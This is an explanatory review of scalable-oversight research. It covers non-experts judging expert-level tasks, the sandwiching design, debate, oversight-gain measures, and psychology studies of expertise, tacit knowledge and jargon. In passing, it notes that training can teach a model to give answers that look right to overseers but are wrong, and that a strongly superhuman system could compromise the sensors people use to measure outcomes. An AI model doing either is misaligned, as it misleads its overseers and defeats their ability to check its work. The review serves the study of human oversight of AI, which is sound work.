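# Non-experts judging expert-level tasks as a stand-in for humans overseeing superhuman AI

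## Why non-experts stand in for future overseers

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they outperform their supervisors at the task. Today's language models learn partly from human judgments. People compare or grade a model's answers, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Outside training, people also have to decide whether to act on what a model has written. In both cases, the person who must judge the output is the overseer, and oversight works only as long as that person can tell whether the output is right or good.

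Researchers mostly use a substitute to study what happens when an overseer can't tell whether an answer is right. They give laypeople a task from medicine, law or science, where laypeople are people without advanced training in that field or a closely related one. The laypeople judge the answers, often with help from a model that knows more than they do. Researchers then score their verdicts against an expert reference, which is either the judgment of specialists or a set of verified answers. The expertise gap, the difference in knowledge and skill between the overseer and a specialist, stands in for the gap that may one day separate specialists from a superhuman system.

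In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" to describe the problem of training AI well with limited human time. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on limited human ability, since it concerns overseeing "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence about them comes from experiments.

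### Judging work one could not have produced

People can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who has never written code can run a program and see that it crashes. But overseers can't see a flaw if spotting it takes knowledge they lack. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give the example of deciding whether a particular injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They add that some questions span so many specialties that no one person knows enough, and that a sufficiently advanced AI might answer from deeper expertise than any human has.

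Experts already face a version of this problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes specialists becoming narrower as tasks get harder, until an expert may be unable to confirm the right answer but can still rule out some options. *Can we safely automate alignment research* describes a similar difficulty with AI-written conceptual research, which has no score to track. People can only evaluate it by thinking about it, a method the essay describes as comparatively weak.

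Training makes the problem worse, because rewarding answers that look right to overseers teaches the model to produce such answers even when they are wrong. This can happen without any intention to deceive. As Irving and Askell point out, a system that learns from human data might have no notion of truth separate from what people say is best. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting dependency trap, in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is unreliable or hard to come by, but need human judgment to be confident that the AI is reliable there.

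Directly studying how humans oversee superhuman AI would require a superhuman system and someone able to check the overseers' judgments. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022 that systems broadly exceeding human abilities did not yet exist. Better models remove that obstacle but make the judgments harder to check. Once a system's answers are beyond the best specialists, an experimenter could record that overseers approved 85% of them but could not tell whether those approvals were correct.

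Irving and Askell faced this problem in their work on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. They wanted to use debate for questions with no other source of truth, because if there were one, developers would simply train on it. But without one, nobody could check whether debate had produced the correct answer. Their solution was to start with questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judge does not.

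### From expert debates to the sandwich

The AI systems of 2019 could not hold a serious debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed putting people in every role. In their "domain expert debate", two specialists argue a question from their own field in front of a lay judge. One defends the answer the field accepts and the other lies. The question must have a plausible false answer, the judge must not know the true one beforehand, and the judge needs at least some facts to check.

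At OpenAI, Irving and Askell informally tried having laypeople judge debates about theoretical computer science. In one debate, about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal, the judge mistook the liar for the honest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater, who couldn't see what the judge was thinking, never corrected the mistake. In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain kind of logic problem, judges could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest side. Two anecdotes prove very little, and Irving and Askell did not present the transcripts as real data, but they took the debates to suggest that an overseer who can ask questions may succeed where a silent one fails.

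Two years later Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, included an actual AI system, the language model GPT-3, in the experiment. GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and Cotra suspected this was enough for it to give better health advice than people on Reddit or Facebook. But it did not do so reliably. GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so it might well answer a question about an illness the way a random internet user would. The problem was how people who understand less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice and know when they had it.

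Cotra called such a model narrowly superhuman, meaning better than some sizeable group of people at a particular task. A good test case also needs what Cotra called a fuzzy task, such as giving advice or summarising research, where no simple formula can measure how well the model did and people have to judge. The board game Go does not qualify. The Go program AlphaGo Zero probably makes moves that top players could not even recognise as good, but the rules determine who has won, and the program needs no other training signal.

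Cotra proposed "sandwiching" the model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable, then finding ways to help the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who can't code would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. People who know very little economics or physics would do the same for a model that answers long questions in those fields. For translation between English and French, the overseers would speak only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary for the other. To help the overseers, Cotra suggested using models that explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers, and splitting a problem up among many people.

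A company that only wanted a good product would hire the best overseers it could find. Sandwiching experiments deliberately use non-experts instead, because the aim is to practice overseeing AI without experts. Recchia and colleagues credit the proposal to Cotra and say Irving and Askell anticipated it.

### The experimental design

Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, turned the proposal into a research design and made the health example more specific. In their version, a group of non-clinicians tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The model has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, along with a great deal of outdated and debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The group might question it in many different ways and accept only the answers that it gives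 consistently and supports with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues suggest this as a first thing to try, with no guarantee that it works.

The design has three roles:

- The non-expert participants understand the task and want it done well, but they lack some crucial skill or knowledge. Without assistance they can neither perform the task reliably nor oversee a model that performs it.
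- The model has most or all of the knowledge that the task requires and does not reliably apply it.
- The experts can judge the work fully and make a good-faith effort to do so. Their verdicts serve only as a reference.

The description of the model matters because oversight can't draw out knowledge the model doesn't have. Bowman and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning or showing it a few good examples, would make it perform well. They count it as misaligned if it is capable but still performs badly when simply asked to do the task. In a sandwiching experiment, non-experts try to close the gap between what the model can do and what it does when asked.

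The work runs in an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the non-experts try to get good performance out of the model, revise their approach and try again, without any help from experts or anything experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. This tests their confidence as well as their skill, since a group that stops too early has failed even if its method was promising. In the outer loop, which starts only after the non-experts stop, experts compare the result with what a model does under their own careful supervision.

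In the outer loop, researchers use the experts' verdict to change the oversight technique, then send non-experts through the inner loop again. They finish by judging whether any technique of the kind they are studying is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures are likely to be. Bowman and colleagues ultimately want a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt without expert feedback, because that feedback would not be available for a system that outperforms every expert.

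The full design is slow and expensive, so Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in two ways for their first experiment, in which participants who could chat with a model did better than both the model alone and their own unaided attempts. First, they kept the model fixed, so participants could talk to it but could not retrain it or look inside it. This excludes many techniques, but they think a success still counts for nearly as much as one under the full design, because reliably getting the right behaviour through conversation would solve the problem for some purposes, and developers could use the answers to improve the model.

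They also replaced the live experts with stored answers to multiple-choice tests. This makes an experiment far easier to run, but researchers can no longer measure as precisely how well an expert would have done with the same model, so the ceiling becomes an estimate. Multiple-choice questions with one right answer are also very different from the fuzzy tasks that Cotra had in mind.

More recent work keeps these roles but changes the task. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert is a user who knows too little about software development to specify a product fully, and the model writes the requirements document for them. Success means that the result comes close to what expert supervision would have achieved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) applies the setup to training and tests whether hearing a debate lets a weaker judge reward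 a stronger model more accurately.

### Four accuracies and two measures

When every question has a correct answer, a sandwiching experiment can be described by four percentages, each of which is the share of questions that someone gets right. The last column gives a hypothetical example.

| Symbol | Who answers | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| h | The non-experts alone | 40% |
| m | The model alone | 70% |
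| a | The non-experts with the model's help (assisted accuracy) | 78% |
| e | The experts | 90% |

The sandwich requires h to be lower than m, and m to be lower than e. The first measure, the oversight gain, compares the assisted overseers with whichever of the two parties does better alone:

oversight gain = a − max(h, m)

In the invented case, the model is the better party, at 70%, so the gain is 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points. Comparing a with h instead would overstate the gain at 38 points, because 30 of those points come from access to a better-informed model. Overseers who show complete deference, accepting every answer without an independent reason to think it right, would score 70%, which is 30 points above their unaided 40% but gives an oversight gain of zero.

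Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Overseers might add 8 points by correcting 12 of its wrong answers and spoiling 4 of its right ones, which would bring the score to 78. If they corrected the same 12 but spoiled 20, the score would fall to 62, and their oversight would have done harm.

This kind of harm is common enough to justify the strict comparison. Recchia and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI was the stronger party, as in a sandwiching experiment, the combination typically did worse than the AI alone.

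A gain of 8 points means one thing when 10 were available and another when 40 were. The second measure therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement:

share of the gap closed = (a − max(h, m)) / (e − max(h, m))

Here the gap between the model's own performance and the experts' is 90 − 70 = 20 points. The overseers have closed 8 of those points, or 40%.

This share is sensitive to noise when e and m are close. If the experts lead the model by only 2 points, one point of noise in the assisted score moves the share by 50 percentage points. Once the model matches the experts, the denominator is zero, so the share is undefined at the point where superhuman performance begins.

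### From lay overseers to future ones

Findings from this method apply to superhuman systems only if what helps a layperson judge an expert's work also helps an expert judge a superhuman system's work. Cotra argued that this could hold if researchers kept the experts' knowledge out of the tools that assist the less capable group, and if similar tools had worked in several domains and for people at several levels of ability. She then saw no particular reason for the tools to stop working when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable, though she was very unsure how oversight would look once models surpassed the experts. On this view, most of the research and development could happen now, while experts can still check the results.

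Irving and Askell had already suggested a more modest inference. They thought a finding that one debate format is reliably better than another was more likely to carry over than a finding that a format leads to the truth with 90% confidence, which may hold for simple tasks and fail later. Similarly, the technique that closed the most of the gap measured above might still be the one to choose with a far stronger model, although nobody would expect a figure such as 40% to stay the same.

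Cotra also considered the case where no human outperforms the model and so none can form the upper slice of the sandwich, such as a model that picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analysts. Researchers could train one version on feedback from those analysts and another on feedback from ordinary people, giving both groups the best assistance available. If the assistance works, the two versions should behave alike, because a person's own expertise should hardly matter.

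Researchers could also check the model in hindsight. After a year, they could see which stocks went up and compare the model with one trained on those outcomes. Cotra was willing to use outcomes for testing in this way, but she found it frightening to depend on them for training. She warned that a strongly superhuman system could compromise the cameras and sensors people use to measure outcomes.

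## How experts and novices see the same problem

Psychologists who compared experts with novices found that the two groups differ in their problem representation, the way a person mentally organises a problem before solving it, as well as in the facts they know. A model can close much of the gap in facts by supplying them. For example, a layperson judging a medical answer can ask what each drug does. The difference in problem representation is harder to make up for in conversation.

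### Chunks on a chessboard

A beginner at chess knows the same rules as a master. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied what separates them and found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. He also found that masters could rebuild a position from memory almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds, while weaker players could not.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then set it up from memory on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games and had 24 to 26 pieces. Chase and Simon made the others by scattering the pieces from a real position at random.

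On the real middle-game positions, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On the random boards, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from recognising something in the real positions that was missing from the random boards, not from having a better memory in general.

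Chase and Simon's explanation was the chunk, a familiar group of pieces that a player remembers as a single item. Everyone's short-term memory holds only a few items, but one of a master's items may be a castled king and the pawns in front of it. They timed the players placing pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Consecutive pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand on neighbouring squares or share a colour. After a longer pause, the next piece was related to the last about as often as expected by chance. More than 75% of the master's chunks were familiar patterns: pawn chains, castled-king positions and clusters of pieces of one colour.

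Chase and Simon predicted that if all players have the same memory capacity, better players should recall larger chunks but the same number of them. The master's chunks were larger at first, but he also recalled more of them than the beginner did, 7.7 per middle-game position against 5.3. They suggested that he might be organising chunks into bigger structures, or filling gaps from his knowledge of how such positions usually look.

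The result for random boards also needed a correction. Gobet and Simon pooled the available studies in 1996 and found that experts have a small but robust advantage on random positions, as the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* explains. A few small, familiar patterns still occur by chance on random boards, and experts recognize them. An experiment with three players was unlikely to detect an effect that small.

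### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser looked for a similar kind of recognition in physics. Their experts were eight advanced doctoral students, and their novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems on cards into groups according to how they would solve them. They had no pencil and paper, so they couldn't work out the solutions first.

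Experts and novices made about the same number of piles, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, and each group nearly reproduced its own piles when sorting the cards again. The experts were slower the first time, taking 45 seconds per problem while the novices took 30.

Novices mostly sorted the problems by surface features, which are the objects a problem mentions, the physics terms in its text or the physical layout it describes. Six of the eight novices had a pile for springs and four had one for inclined planes. Experts mostly sorted by deep features, meaning the physical law that governs the solution, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. Seven novices paired one problem about a block on an inclined plane with another, while six experts paired the first with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy solves both.

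In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the same objects appeared in problems that required different physical laws. Two of the problems are identical except for the final question. A man holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block, and he descends from a height X to the ground as the block rises. Solvers must find the tension in the rope in one problem and the man's landing speed in the other.

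Suppose the man has a mass of 60 kg, the block has a mass of 40 kg, and he descends 4 metres from rest, with gravity rounded to 10 m/s². To find the tension T, a solver applies Newton's second law to each body separately, where a is the acceleration they share:

man: 600 − T = 60a

block: T − 400 = 40a

Adding the two equations gives 200 = 100a, so a is 2 m/s² and T is 480 newtons.

The speed is simpler to find by comparing the energy at the start and the end, which doesn't involve the tension. The man loses 60 × 10 × 4 = 2,400 joules of potential energy and the block gains 1,600. The remaining 800 joules go into the motion of both bodies, so 800 = ½ × 100 × v², and v is 4 m/s.

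Suppose a model answers the tension question by saying that the rope has to hold up the block, so the tension is 40 times 10, or 400 newtons. The multiplication and units are correct, but the block is accelerating upwards, so the tension must be greater than the block's weight. An overseer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong, while one who first asks whether anything is accelerating will reject the answer almost at once.

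One novice in the second study put two force problems and two energy problems into a single pile, which he described as "Always a block of some mass hanging down". A physics professor sorted the problems by law and differed from the researchers' classification only once. A fourth-year undergraduate fell in between, grouping by law but then splitting the force problems by whether they involved pulleys, springs or slopes. Chi and colleagues reported only one person at each of these levels, so this is at most weak evidence of a progression.

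The researchers also gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about each type of problem, such as inclined planes. One novice listed the angle of the slope, the mass of the block and the friction without giving a method for using them, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and said when each would apply.

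In the last study, two physicists who had taught mechanics and two students with an A in the subject read the 20 problems and described their basic approach to each. The physicists named a law almost every time and seemed to disagree on only three problems. The students either spoke in generalities or started writing equations. When asked which features had guided them, the students cited things in the text, such as friction or a pulley, while the physicists often cited things that weren't in it, such as a "before and after" situation.

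In a separate exercise, eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them decide how difficult each problem was. The experts usually circled fewer words, and the novices circled nearly all of those too, so the novices had not simply missed the important words. Chi and colleagues concluded that experts infer more from the same words by drawing on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. If they are right, a model's highlighting of the key passage will not by itself let an overseer infer what an expert would.

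### Attempts to repeat the sorting result

The main sorting study had sixteen participants, and some of the follow-ups had only two per group. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that attempts to repeat the result fail more often than not. This claim is based on an informal survey of physics education researchers, who rarely publish such failures.

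Wolf and colleagues describe Veldhuis's attempt to replicate the original study with 94 introductory students and 20 physics professors. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from a problem set that imitated the original, or from a second set of ordinary textbook problems. The expected difference between students and professors appeared only with sets he had designed so that each problem combined one surface feature with one physical law. The professors sorted these problems by law, as predicted, but the students' sorting was more complex than the original account suggested.

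Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, tested about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors. They could recover only seven of the original 24 problems because Chi's team had discarded the rest. When students sorted those seven, 19% used a category for ramps, compared with half of the original novices, and 44% used linear kinematics, the description of motion in a straight line. Chi and colleagues had counted linear kinematics as an expert category, and none of their eight novices had used it. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have forgotten some mechanics, whereas their own students were taking it at the time.

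Mason and Singh also had physics lecturers help define which categories were good, meaning based on the underlying principle. Students in the calculus-based course placed an average of 34.4% of problems in good categories, compared with 18.7% for students in the algebra-based course. Many of the calculus students did as well as some graduate students, and Chi and colleagues had used graduate students as their experts. Professors did much better than graduate students.

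Mason and Singh did not try to repeat the study with the rope problems. Some of those problems can be solved correctly in more than one way. For instance, the man's landing speed can also be found from the forces. Chi and colleagues had classified each of these problems by the law that gave the simplest or most elegant solution. When Mason and Singh asked professors whether elegance should decide what counts as expert sorting, the professors disagreed, and many thought any correct method should count.

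In their own experiment, Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems into piles. The number and size of the piles did not distinguish the two groups. Most of the variation in which problems people grouped together came from a habit unrelated to expertise. Some people, whom the researchers called stackers, made a few large piles, while others, called spreaders, made many small ones.

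Surface features can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people whether two mechanics problems would be solved similarly. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but a surface resemblance clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mainly on surface features, although they could use principles.

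These studies suggest that experts and novices differ in degree rather than in kind, and that the size of the difference depends on the problems and on who counts as an expert. In sandwiching experiments, a participant's level of education is therefore a poor guide to how that person will see a task, so researchers need to measure unaided accuracy directly. An expert reference can also contain errors caused by surface resemblance, particularly if the experts are graduate students.

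### What readers check when they judge

An overseer judges someone else's finished work, which is a different task from sorting or solving problems. Checking a mathematical proof is a closer test, because the reader has to decide whether another person's argument holds. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged whether proofs were valid. The students spent proportionately more of their time on surface features of the arguments. The mathematicians were more inclined to move their attention back and forth within a proof, as a reader must to check whether one statement follows from another.

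Even the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid, so experts can't always provide a reliable answer to check other judgments against. But novices do far worse. Earlier research found that they often judge proofs no better than chance, according to *A summary of "Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs"*, a set of slides from the University of British Columbia. Some undergraduates accept a proof of a theorem's converse as a proof of the theorem. Each step may be sound, but the proof establishes a different statement. This is like accepting an argument that every square is a rectangle as proof that every rectangle is a square.

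Telling people to check a proof may not change how they read it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked experts and novices to read one proof to understand it and another to check whether it was valid. The readers' eye movements differed negligibly between the two tasks.

Outside mathematics, the most useful check may be to look beyond the document. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Historians and students often fell for features that are easy to manipulate, such as an official appearance. Fact checkers tended to leave an unfamiliar site quickly and open new tabs to find out who was behind it. Stanford News (2017) reported that they were also the fastest and most accurate group. The historians' professional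 skill at evaluating sources did not carry over to websites, where anyone can imitate the signs of a trustworthy source.

These studies bear on three mistakes that a non-expert overseer might make, and the evidence for each is different:

- **Checking the wrong thing.** Researchers have tested this directly, with proofs and with websites. In both cases, less expert readers gave more attention to features that say little about whether the content is right.
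- **Missing that a solution uses the wrong principle.** For physics this is an inference. Chi and colleagues showed that novices often don't organise problems by principle, but they never asked anyone to find the error in a worked solution. Students who accept a proof of the converse make a comparable mistake.
- **Taking fluency for correctness.** This is also an inference. Wineburg and McGrew's participants trusted sites that looked official, which is related. A direct test would give novices the same wrong solution in polished and clumsy versions, and none of these studies did that.

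### Knowing when one is out of one's depth

An overseer who can't judge an answer could still do well by recognising this and withholding approval. Mason and Singh count knowing what one does and does not know as part of expertise in physics. If that is right, novices may lack the skill they need to recognise when they can't judge an answer.

The best-known evidence comes from Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They tested university students on humour, grammar and logic, and asked them how they thought they compared with other students. Those who scored in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile, but placed themselves at the 62nd. In a follow-up to the grammar test, low scorers were also worse than high scorers at grading other students' answers. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to give a right answer are often the same ones needed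 to recognise one.

Critics replied that much of this pattern would appear even if low scorers were no worse than others at judging themselves. Suppose every student guesses that they rank at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter has an average true rank of 12.5, so these students overestimate themselves by an average of 47.5 points. The top quarter has an average true rank of 87.5, so they underestimate themselves by an average of 27.5. A graph of these results would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, although every student is equally ignorant of their own rank. Luck on the test adds to the effect, because some people score in the bottom quarter by chance and their self-estimates reflect their higher actual ability.

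Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to avoid both problems. They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their scores on a reasoning test, using methods that do not divide people into quarters. They found little sign that less able people were worse at judging themselves, and concluded that the Dunning-Kruger effect is mostly a statistical artefact.

The criticism weakens the claim that incompetent people fail to recognize their own incompetence, but it does not show that novices' confidence is reliable. In the example where everyone guesses the 60th percentile, a person's guess contains no information about how well they did. This matters for the inner loop of a sandwiching experiment, where non-experts stop once they are convinced that the model's answers are good. But Kruger and Dunning's students rated their own ability, while an overseer has to decide whether to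 trust a particular answer from a model. Researchers have to measure separately how well non-experts make that decision.

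## Tacit knowledge and specialist vocabulary

An overseer who can question a model still faces two obstacles. Experts have never put some of their knowledge into words, so a model trained on their writing may have little of it to pass on. They do express much more of their knowledge, but in specialist vocabulary that outsiders don't know. A glossary might help with the second obstacle, but not the first.

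### What experts cannot say

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, who summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing what people attend to from what they rely on while attending to it. Someone hammering a nail watches the nail and relies on the feel of the hammer in their palm. A pianist who starts concentrating on their fingers may lose track of the piece. Rules don't replace this kind of knowledge. Polanyi worked out the rule by which cyclists keep their balance, which relates the curve they steer to their speed and the angle of their lean. Hardly any cyclist knows the rule, and learning it would not teach anyone to ride.

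In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories by following scientists' attempts to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, when nobody else had got past about half that pressure. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their scientists, and later interviewed people at five laboratories in North America.

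Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although much had been published about it and several groups had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or one laboratory had sent staff to the other. Twice, scientists told him they had tried and failed to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one.

Even the scientists with working lasers didn't fully know what made them work. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and a fourth built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

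Scientists kept some of the missing knowledge secret because their laboratories were competing. One at the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins (2001) later defined tacit knowledge broadly, as what scientists can pass on in person but cannot, or did not, set out in words, formulae or diagrams. The difference between "cannot" and "did not" matters for oversight because a model could explain an unwritten trick once someone had written it down, but no explanation would be enough to teach a skill like riding a bicycle.

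### Novices in a biology laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with practical work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work alone on five biology tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the time, and 76 to use only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

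The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with model access (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed it. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

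They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that model access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. But people with model access tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the group with models rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may convey some tacit skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, better than text. However, participants could switch between several models, so these ratings don't show that video was more useful than all the models together.

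The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the model group succeeded. The models were less useful for a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, even though that knowledge can be written down. They often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the background to recognise an incorrect answer or to know what to ask next. If so, some novices failed in the laboratory because they could not oversee the model effectively.

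### Talking a specialty without practising it

An overseer only has to judge work, so they may not need some of the tacit skills required to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk about it as its practitioners do. They argue that people can acquire interactional expertise without contributory expertise by talking with practitioners for long enough, and that their technical judgments can then be as good as a practitioner's. Reviewers of grant applications and managers of technical projects often rely on interactional expertise.

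Collins spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He could discuss their work over lunch, but he couldn't do the calculations or help build the apparatus. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests of how much he had learned.

In the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers with the names removed and tried to pick out Collins. Seven couldn't tell, and the other two took Collins for the physicist. The test was lenient in some ways, since it excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited out clues in the writing style.

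About a decade later, when Collins had much less contact with the field, he tried a harder version with eight new questions. This time the people answering also included astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and social scientists who knew Collins's research. Markers gave each anonymous answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The average totals were:

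| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 physicists from other fields | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |

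The specialists scored Collins almost as highly as their own colleagues, and scored the astronomers and astrophysicists only slightly above the social scientists. The last column, from social scientists with no connection to the field, is most like lay oversight. These judges gave everyone between 17 and 20 points, which did not separate the specialists from the rest. Physics training was not enough either, since one of the two physicists from other fields clearly preferred the specialists' answers but the other's marks were close to random.

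These numbers are only suggestive because there were so few markers, and Collins was both the experimenter and a subject. Collins and Evans call it a bold conjecture, which may be wrong, that talk alone can make someone as fluent as a practitioner. Ribeiro found that people with more practical experience tend to understand a field better. Collins and Evans reply that practical experience usually brings more conversation, so the finding doesn't show which of the two matters.

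Interactional expertise also goes out of date. When Collins marked the answers himself, he marked the physicists down on a question about why a detector was built underground. After many enquiries, he learned that the accepted explanation had changed during the previous ten years, and that he had judged their correct answers by the old one.

### How jargon affects lay readers

Most laypeople meet a field's vocabulary without such immersion. Shulman and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, had 650 people read about scientific topics with or without jargon. Jargon made the text harder to process, even for readers who had definitions of the terms. It also affected people's reported interest in science and how well they thought they understood it. In Physics Today's *Speak plainly to attract people to STEM, study suggests*,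 Shulman attributes this to difficult words making readers feel the message isn't meant for them.

*Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues, 2019), which used the same participants, found that the difficulty of reading jargon made people more resistant to persuasion. The finding about definitions is based on participants' ratings of how easy each paragraph was to read, according to Lab Manager's *Jargon Kills Interest in Science*. Definitions might still help someone notice a false claim, even if they don't make reading feel easier.

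Jargon can also make a bad explanation more appealing. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people and found that, under some conditions, jargon made explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Readers assumed that the technical terms filled gaps in incomplete explanations. "This drug makes people sleepy because of its soporific action" is as circular as "this drug makes people sleepy because it causes drowsiness", but a reader who doesn't know the word "soporific" may assume it refers to a mechanism.

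The two sets of results are compatible, because a reader can find a text unpleasant and still assume it contains a good explanation. Plain writing isn't a safe sign of quality either. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, avoiding jargon made readers think better of the communicator's integrity. A model could gain the same trust for a wrong answer by writing it in simple words.

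Cruz and Lombrozo found that when people first tried to produce an explanation themselves, they were less impressed by poor explanations with jargon and more accurately judged their own ability to explain. Overseers could do the same before reading a model's answer, though this would take some time.

### Why looking up each term may not be enough

Suppose a model recommends clarithromycin to a patient who takes warfarin. Clarithromycin can strengthen the effect of warfarin and cause dangerous bleeding. An overseer looks up both words and learns that clarithromycin treats bacterial infections and warfarin stops blood from clotting too easily. Both definitions are correct, and the recommendation seems reasonable. To discover the danger, the overseer has to ask about the two drugs together, and neither definition gives them a reason to do so.

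Checking how unfamiliar terms affect each other quickly becomes impractical for a layperson. An answer with 12 such terms needs only 12 definitions, but it contains 66 pairs of terms that might interact, and specialists know which few to check. Some terms also don't look technical. When a lawyer writes that a promise "lacked consideration", they mean that the other side gave nothing in return, but a layperson may think the promise was careless and see no reason to look the word up.

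A non-expert can follow a clear explanation without noticing what it leaves out. Collins and Evans reproduce part of an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level required, so the longer arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Most readers can follow this and might well accept it. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement the large detectors would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that a different arrangement could bring new noise, although he considered that kind of noise a routine engineering problem.

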